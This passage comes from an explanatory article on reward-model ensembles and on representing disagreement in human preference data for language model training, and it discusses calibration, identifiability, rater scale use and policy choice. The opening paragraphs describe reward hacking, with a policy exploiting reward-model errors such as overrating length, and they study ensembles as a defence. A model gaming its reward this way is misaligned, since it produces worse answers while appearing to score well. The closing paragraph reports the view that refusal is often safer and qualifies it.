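Some developers instead build ensembles of reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. A policy trained on a single reward model can learn to exploit those mistakes, for instance by writing longer answers if the model overrates length. Several models trained to predict the same quality may make different mistakes, in which case averaging their scores cancels some of them. Disagreement between these models is a sign of error, whereas disagreement in a pairwise-calibrated ensemble is meant to represent differences between people's preferences, so averaging its scores would remove that information.

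Neither kind can remove a mistake that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this case. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

A panel of J reward models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent models. This is another effective number, based on correlated errors instead of weights. At ρ = 0.5, four models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 2. When Afrin and Shihab tested reward models from three families, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

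Averaging still helped a little. In a test on 120 mathematics problems, panels of five models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to choose.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's own scores can't reveal an error that all its models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better, and disagreement between the models doesn't change. Only outside evidence can separate the two cases, and the calibration error uses held-out human votes for this. The ranking test had no votes, so its τ can't rule out that the eight components all overrate the same kind of bad answer, even if they differ on many other things.

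Halpern and colleagues start all eight components from the same checkpoint, which may make shared mistakes more likely. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles protect better against reward-model error when their members already differ before fine-tuning. Halpern's later components can correct a shared mistake only if it shows up in the training votes.

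### Rewarding or penalising disagreement

Diversity can also be part of the training objective. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, a July 2026 study, tests this with text classifiers on four datasets whose annotators disagreed about misogyny, abuse, hate speech or offensiveness. Each classifier learned from one randomly chosen annotator's label per text. The researchers then froze the classifiers and optimized how many to use, up to ten, and how to weight them.

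The objective includes a term that sums, over all pairs of classifiers, the average distance between their predictions multiplied by both their weights. When there are two options and each classifier gives its whole vote to one of them, this sum is twice the weighted disagreement rate. The term rewards disagreement if its sign is negative and penalises it if positive. The table gives the cross-entropy against annotators' votes on test data (lower is better) for two versions of the objective. One scores a single classifier drawn at random according to the weights, and the other scores the ensemble's averaged prediction.

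| Dataset | Single classifier, rewarded | Single classifier, penalised | Average, rewarded | Average, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny | 0.610 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.599 |
| Abusive dialogue | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.242 |
| Brexit hate speech | 0.347 | 0.449 | 0.662 | 0.374 |
| Offensive posts | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

When the objective scored each classifier separately, rewarding disagreement did better on all four datasets. When it scored the classifiers' average prediction, rewarding disagreement did better on only one, by a negligible margin. The squared-error decomposition suggests that this is because scoring classifiers separately leaves out the diversity term, which a reward for disagreement roughly restores. An objective that scores the average already includes that term, so adding the reward counts diversity twice. This only partly explains the results,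 because in a third version, which adds up every classifier's own loss, rewarding disagreement did better on two datasets and worse on the other two.

Whether rewarding or penalising disagreement works better also depends on the evaluation measure. With this third version, adding a reward for disagreement to the combined objective lowered cross-entropy by 0.099 on average but increased the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute errors over the options, by 0.010. A penalty raised cross-entropy by 0.011 and reduced the distance by 0.009. Most texts had between two and seven annotators, few enough for absolute error to favour overconfident predictions, so the increase in distance is weak evidence against rewarding disagreement.

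The complete method also did better than Weak Ensemble Learning, an earlier method with no diversity term, on some measures but not others:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, earlier and new | Soft Brier score, earlier and new | Manhattan distance, earlier and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny | 0.639 and 0.572 | 0.265 and 0.218 | 0.503 and 0.537 |
| Abusive dialogue | 0.558 and 0.215 | 0.070 and 0.064 | 0.171 and 0.185 |
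| Brexit hate speech | 0.589 and 0.344 | 0.086 and 0.080 | 0.259 and 0.271 |
| Offensive posts | 0.625 and 0.509 | 0.161 and 0.109 | 0.363 and 0.365 |

On abusive dialogue, cross-entropy fell by 62%, but the Brier score fell by only 8%. Much of the gain in cross-entropy probably came from avoiding predictions close to 0 or 1. The new method also differed in how it set the ensemble's weights and size and in how it handled rare labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

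The researchers choose whether to reward or penalise diversity based on performance on validation data. They concede that their method can't distinguish real differences of opinion from the effects of sparse or inconsistent labelling. A penalty may perform better because people mostly agree, or because too few people labelled each text to reveal their disagreements.

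## What does a good match reveal about the people and the systems trained on it?

An ensemble can have a calibration error of zero, with components that disagree exactly as often as people do, and still misrepresent those people. Different populations can produce identical preference frequencies, so a perfect match doesn't show which population the preferences came from.

Suppose that half the people in one population rank three responses A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A. In a second population, equal numbers of people hold each of the six possible rankings. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but the first choices are quite different:

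| Response | First choices, two opposed halves | First choices, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With pairwise votes from the second population, a developer could train two components, one ranking A-B-C and the other C-B-A, and get a perfect calibration score. Neither component would pick B as the best response, although a third of the people would.

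Different mixtures of rankings can fit the same pairwise frequencies even when the votes aren't evenly split. Three responses have six possible rankings, whose weights must sum to one, so five weights can vary freely and the three pairwise frequencies fix only three of them. With eight responses, 40,319 weights can vary freely and there are only 28 frequencies. Halpern and colleagues cite earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures fit the same frequencies, and they aim for any ensemble that fits rather than the one that produced the votes.

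The pairwise frequencies do set limits on first choices. If shares p and p′ of people prefer A to each of its two rivals, the share who rank A first lies between p + p′ − 1 and the smaller of p and p′. That range is 0 to 50% when both shares are 50%, and 80% to 90% when both are 90%, so pairwise votes narrow down first choices much more when people mostly agree. Occasionally the frequencies determine the whole mixture of rankings. In the cycle with frequencies of 2/3, the only mixture that fits has a third of the people holding each of three rankings.

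### Is a component a group of people?

Most prompts in the human datasets have only one or two pairs, so the more important uncertainty is whether the same people are in the minority from one prompt to the next. Suppose 75% of people prefer the detailed answer to the necklace question, and 75% prefer the detailed answer to a question about houseplants. The same quarter of people may have wanted the short answer both times, or a different quarter may have wanted it each time.

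An ensemble of two components, weighted 0.75 and 0.25, describes the first population, and an ensemble of three, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, describes the second. Both ensembles have zero calibration error on votes from either population. Yet in the first population, a user who chose the short necklace answer would certainly want the short houseplant answer, while in the second, such a user would certainly not want it.

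A trained network's components share features across prompts, so a component that gives higher scores to short answers on one prompt will tend to do so on others. People's preferences may be consistent in the same way, but anonymous vote shares can't confirm this, even on new prompts.

A developer can therefore say that components with a quarter of the weight prefer the short answer to this prompt, as a quarter of the annotators did. The votes don't show that any one of those components represents a group, that its weight is the group's size, or that anyone shares its preferences across prompts. In PersonalLLM, the ten voters are known reward models, so their first choices among the eight responses don't have to be estimated. Researchers could compare those choices with an ensemble's to see how much these limits matter.

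### Lasting disagreement, hesitation and ties

Even on one pair, a vote share can have several explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would each split 50–50 between responses A and B. In one, everyone hesitates and might choose either response on a given day. In another, half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B. In the third, everyone thinks the responses are equally good but has to pick one on the form.

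The same applies to the necklace pair. A 75–25 split could come from a stable majority and minority, or from people who each choose A three times out of four. It could also come from a population in which half prefer A and the other half have no preference and choose at random. In the last two cases, an ensemble would need a component that scores the short answer higher to match the split, even though nobody in the population prefers that answer.

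Asking the same person twice helps to separate lasting disagreement from hesitation. Record a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let V be the variance between people's own average votes. V is zero if everyone leans the same way. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

D_different − D_same = V / 2

where D_different is the probability that two people disagree and D_same is the probability that one person gives two different answers. On the necklace pair, D_different is 0.375. If people contradicted themselves 15% of the time, the difference would be 0.225, so 60% of the disagreement would be lasting.

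The result assumes that a person's leaning doesn't change between the two judgments and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it, which would make hesitation look like a lasting preference. Detecting ties requires a different change, letting annotators abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to meet these assumptions.

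Classifying a single pair this way can take a lot of data. In their simulation, the estimated quantities were at least 0.13 away from the thresholds that separated the cases. At that distance, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated judgments to guarantee a 95% chance of classifying one pair correctly, although the simulation used at most 64. Estimating an average over a dataset takes far less data. One repeated judgment on each of 500 pairs would give D_same a standard error of no more than 0.022, which is small enough to show whether most of the disagreement in MultiPref is lasting.

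### What annotator identities and three-way choices add

If the data record who judged what, a developer can count how many people preferred B to both A and C. That is B's first-choice share, and it separates the two populations in the opening example, where it is zero in one and a third in the other. For three responses, the first-choice shares and pairwise frequencies together give the share of every ranking:

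share ranking A-B-C = p(B over C) − share ranking B first

This works because everyone who prefers B to C ranks either B first or A first, B second and C third. It needs no model of how people choose, as long as each person has a consistent ranking.

Extending the idea to responses nobody has judged requires stronger assumptions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes two results for populations in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model, while Ge and colleagues assume that they always choose the response with the higher reward. In both cases, one comparison per annotator is not enough to identify the distribution of preferences, but two are enough under what the survey calls mild structural conditions.

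A single choice among three responses also gives more information than a choice between two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) adds correlations to the Gaussian reward, so that the model can represent patterns such as people who like A tending to dislike C. The paper proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many sets of means and correlations fit the same pairwise frequencies. For example, when all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

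Knowing how often people pick each response from every set of three is enough to recover both the means and the correlations. The theorem has conditions:

- The frequencies are exact, and people's values for the responses follow a multivariate normal distribution.
- The developer fixes the zero point and the scale, which no choice data could reveal.
- Values vary in every remaining direction, so that every ranking has some chance of occurring. This excludes the population split between A-B-C and C-B-A.

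The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution. With four responses there are 24 possible rankings, so the shares of people who hold each ranking can vary in 23 independent ways. First choices from every pair, every set of three and the full set supply only 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent numbers. Without the assumption, many different populations could produce the same choices, even with all these sets included. A normal distribution also has no separate clusters, so the theorem recovers which tastes go together but not who belongs to which group.

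The time people take to choose is another possible clue. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use it as a sign of how strong a preference is, and argue that a model cannot adapt to an unfamiliar person from choices alone. But their proof concerns a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Under their own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's reward from enough varied choices, so the proof shows a limit of that architecture rather than of the choice data.

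### Generous and harsh raters

When a dataset contains ratings instead of choices, a difference between raters can also be mistaken for a difference between the things they rate. Suppose a generous rater gives A 90 and B 80, while a harsh rater gives them 60 and 50. They agree that A is better, and by how much. But if the dataset contains only the harsh rater's score for A and the generous rater's score for B, B appears to win by 80 to 60.

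Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each person uses the scale, with a formula that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating:

rating = slope × reward + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who spreads ratings widely across the scale has a steep slope. Raj pulls each person's slope and offset towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings, because their estimates are less reliable. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting held-out ratings that 1,394 people in PRISM gave on a scale from 0 to 100.

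| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Each person's own, without adjustment | 23.73 |
| Each person's own, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last method reduced the error by 8.58% compared with one conversion for everyone. The improvement is reliable on average (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%), but predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj also found that the method needs at least five ratings from a person to beat the shared conversion.

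Most of the gain comes from the offsets, which alone reduce the error by 7.46%. An offset adds the same amount to both responses' scores, so it can't change which response a person prefers. A positive slope can't either, and the share of pairs predicted correctly stayed at 68.34%. Differences in scale use therefore can't explain disagreement when each annotator compares both responses directly. They become a problem when developers compare ratings by different people.

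The estimates don't cleanly separate how people use the rating scale from what they value. A person's fitted slope equals the correlation between their ratings and the rewards, multiplied by the spread of their ratings and divided by the spread of the rewards. It can be low because the person uses only a small part of the scale, or because they use all of it but disagree with the reward model. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, so a flat slope is a poor reason to dismiss someone's disagreement as a rating habit.

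Demographics explained little of the variation in offsets. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear effect, and it explained less than 2%. This partly supports avoiding predefined groups, but the offsets describe how people rate, and groups could still differ in what they prefer.

It is also uncertain how well the method generalizes. It reduced the error by 9.66% on a dataset of harm ratings but by only 0.47% on MultiPref, whose annotators gave preferences instead of numerical scores. In a test on HelpSteer2 that grouped ratings by prompt instead of by person, the method increased the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.

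### From matching rewards to matching behaviour

Even a component that did represent a real group might not produce a policy that behaves as the group would like. The starting model also affects what the policy writes. In an appendix, Halpern and colleagues give the probability that an optimally trained policy writes A, given that it writes either A or B:

P(A rather than B) = σ( d/β + ln[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] )

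As before, d is the score gap, β is the strength of the penalty, and π_ref is the starting model. The second term is zero only if the starting model is equally likely to write either response.

Suppose one component has a weight of 0.75 and a gap of 1.10 in favour of A, while the other has a weight of 0.25 and an equal gap in favour of B. Their votes match the necklace frequency exactly. The table shows the formula's results for the two policies, with weighted averages in the last column.

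| Penalty β | Starting odds, A to B | Policy favouring A | Policy favouring B | Weighted average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 25% | 4% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 1 to 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 1 to 9 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 75% |

When the penalty is strong and the starting model tends to give short answers, the policies choose A only 20% of the time, although 75% of people prefer it. The two percentages match again if the penalty is weak.

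But a weak penalty also makes each policy produce little except its favourite response, so users mostly see first choices. Suppose the two components rank the responses A-B-C and C-B-A. Averaged over the two policies, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred to B, which matches the votes. In actual use, half the answers would be A, half would be C, and almost none would be B, so nearly every answer that was either A or B would be A. Reward calibration therefore carries over to policies most reliably when the penalty is weak, which is also when the output depends on first choices that pairwise votes can't identify.

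### One population, several reasonable policies

How to use an ensemble also depends on what the developer owes to people who disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths. The numbers are each type's rewards.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
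|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With β = 0.05 and a starting model that writes each length equally often, four approaches give very different results. The shares are calculated from the rewards, and the first row assumes that the ensemble has found the three real types.

| Approach | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
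| Sample one of three policies by weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One policy trained on the average reward | 50% | Almost 0% | 50% |
| One policy trained for the worst-off type | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| One policy trained on a pooled Bradley-Terry reward | 30% | 39% | 30% |

Sampling by weight preserves variety over many requests, and Halpern and colleagues recommend it particularly for creative work. It is less attractive for a single user. If 75% of people want the detailed necklace answer, always giving it satisfies 75% of them. Giving it 75% of the time and the alternative 25% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies 62.5% on average (0.75² + 0.25²).

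Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing several answers together or combining them into one consensus statement. Showing both necklace answers would give everybody one they like even if the weights are wrong, but users would have more to read. Their third option is to choose the policy that best fits a user's stated preference. This option relies most heavily on interpreting a component as a group of people, because the component has to match the user on prompts where nobody has checked that it does. They consider it better than instructing one model to adopt a viewpoint, which they say often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

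Shirali and colleagues consider the case in which a developer needs a single policy, perhaps because nobody knows a user's type or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They recommend training it on the average reward, which leads to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(average reward of y / β)

Shirali and colleagues' main argument is that choices don't set a common zero point for different types' rewards. Adding 10 to all of type 3's rewards wouldn't change anyone's choices, but it would switch a policy trained for the worst-off type from medium summaries to an even mix of short and long ones. A policy trained on the average reward would stay the same. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards have this stability. Weighting each person equally gives the average reward.

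That argument shows that choices alone are not enough to protect the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do, but it doesn't show that the aim is wrong. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about broad approval would choose the first. Acting on that view requires an assumption or other data to set the zero point.

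The average reward has a similar weakness. A Bradley-Terry model assigns larger reward gaps to people who choose more consistently, so their preferences count for more in the average even if they don't care more about the outcome. Ratings could provide another unit for comparing strength of preference, but people use rating scales differently.

A developer also cannot learn the average from anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any continuous model of choice with at least two types of people. A second choice by the same annotator allows an approximate correction. If every type judges every pair, a developer can train the right policy directly, but only with a method that discards all the pairs on which the types disagree. Using those pairs as well requires a separate reward model for each type, so a developer may need several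 reward models to train even one policy.

Standard training on pooled votes has a different bias. In the summary example, the medium length beats each of the others with 50.3% of the votes, so it gets the highest score even though no type strongly favours it. The advantage is tiny, and the resulting policy still writes all three lengths. Shirali and colleagues found a clearer conflict in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, where pooled scoring and average reward ranked different answers first. Modestly changing which alternatives people compared also changed the pooled winner.

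All these approaches assume that people's preferences should determine the answer. Halpern and colleagues say this is sometimes inappropriate, and that on highly contested or sensitive questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. They add that refusing too often makes a system less useful, and that a neutral-sounding answer can still frame the question in a biased way. The problem is clearer with factual mistakes, because a calibrated ensemble reproduces annotators' mistakes along with their tastes, and sampling by weight would pass those mistakes on to users.
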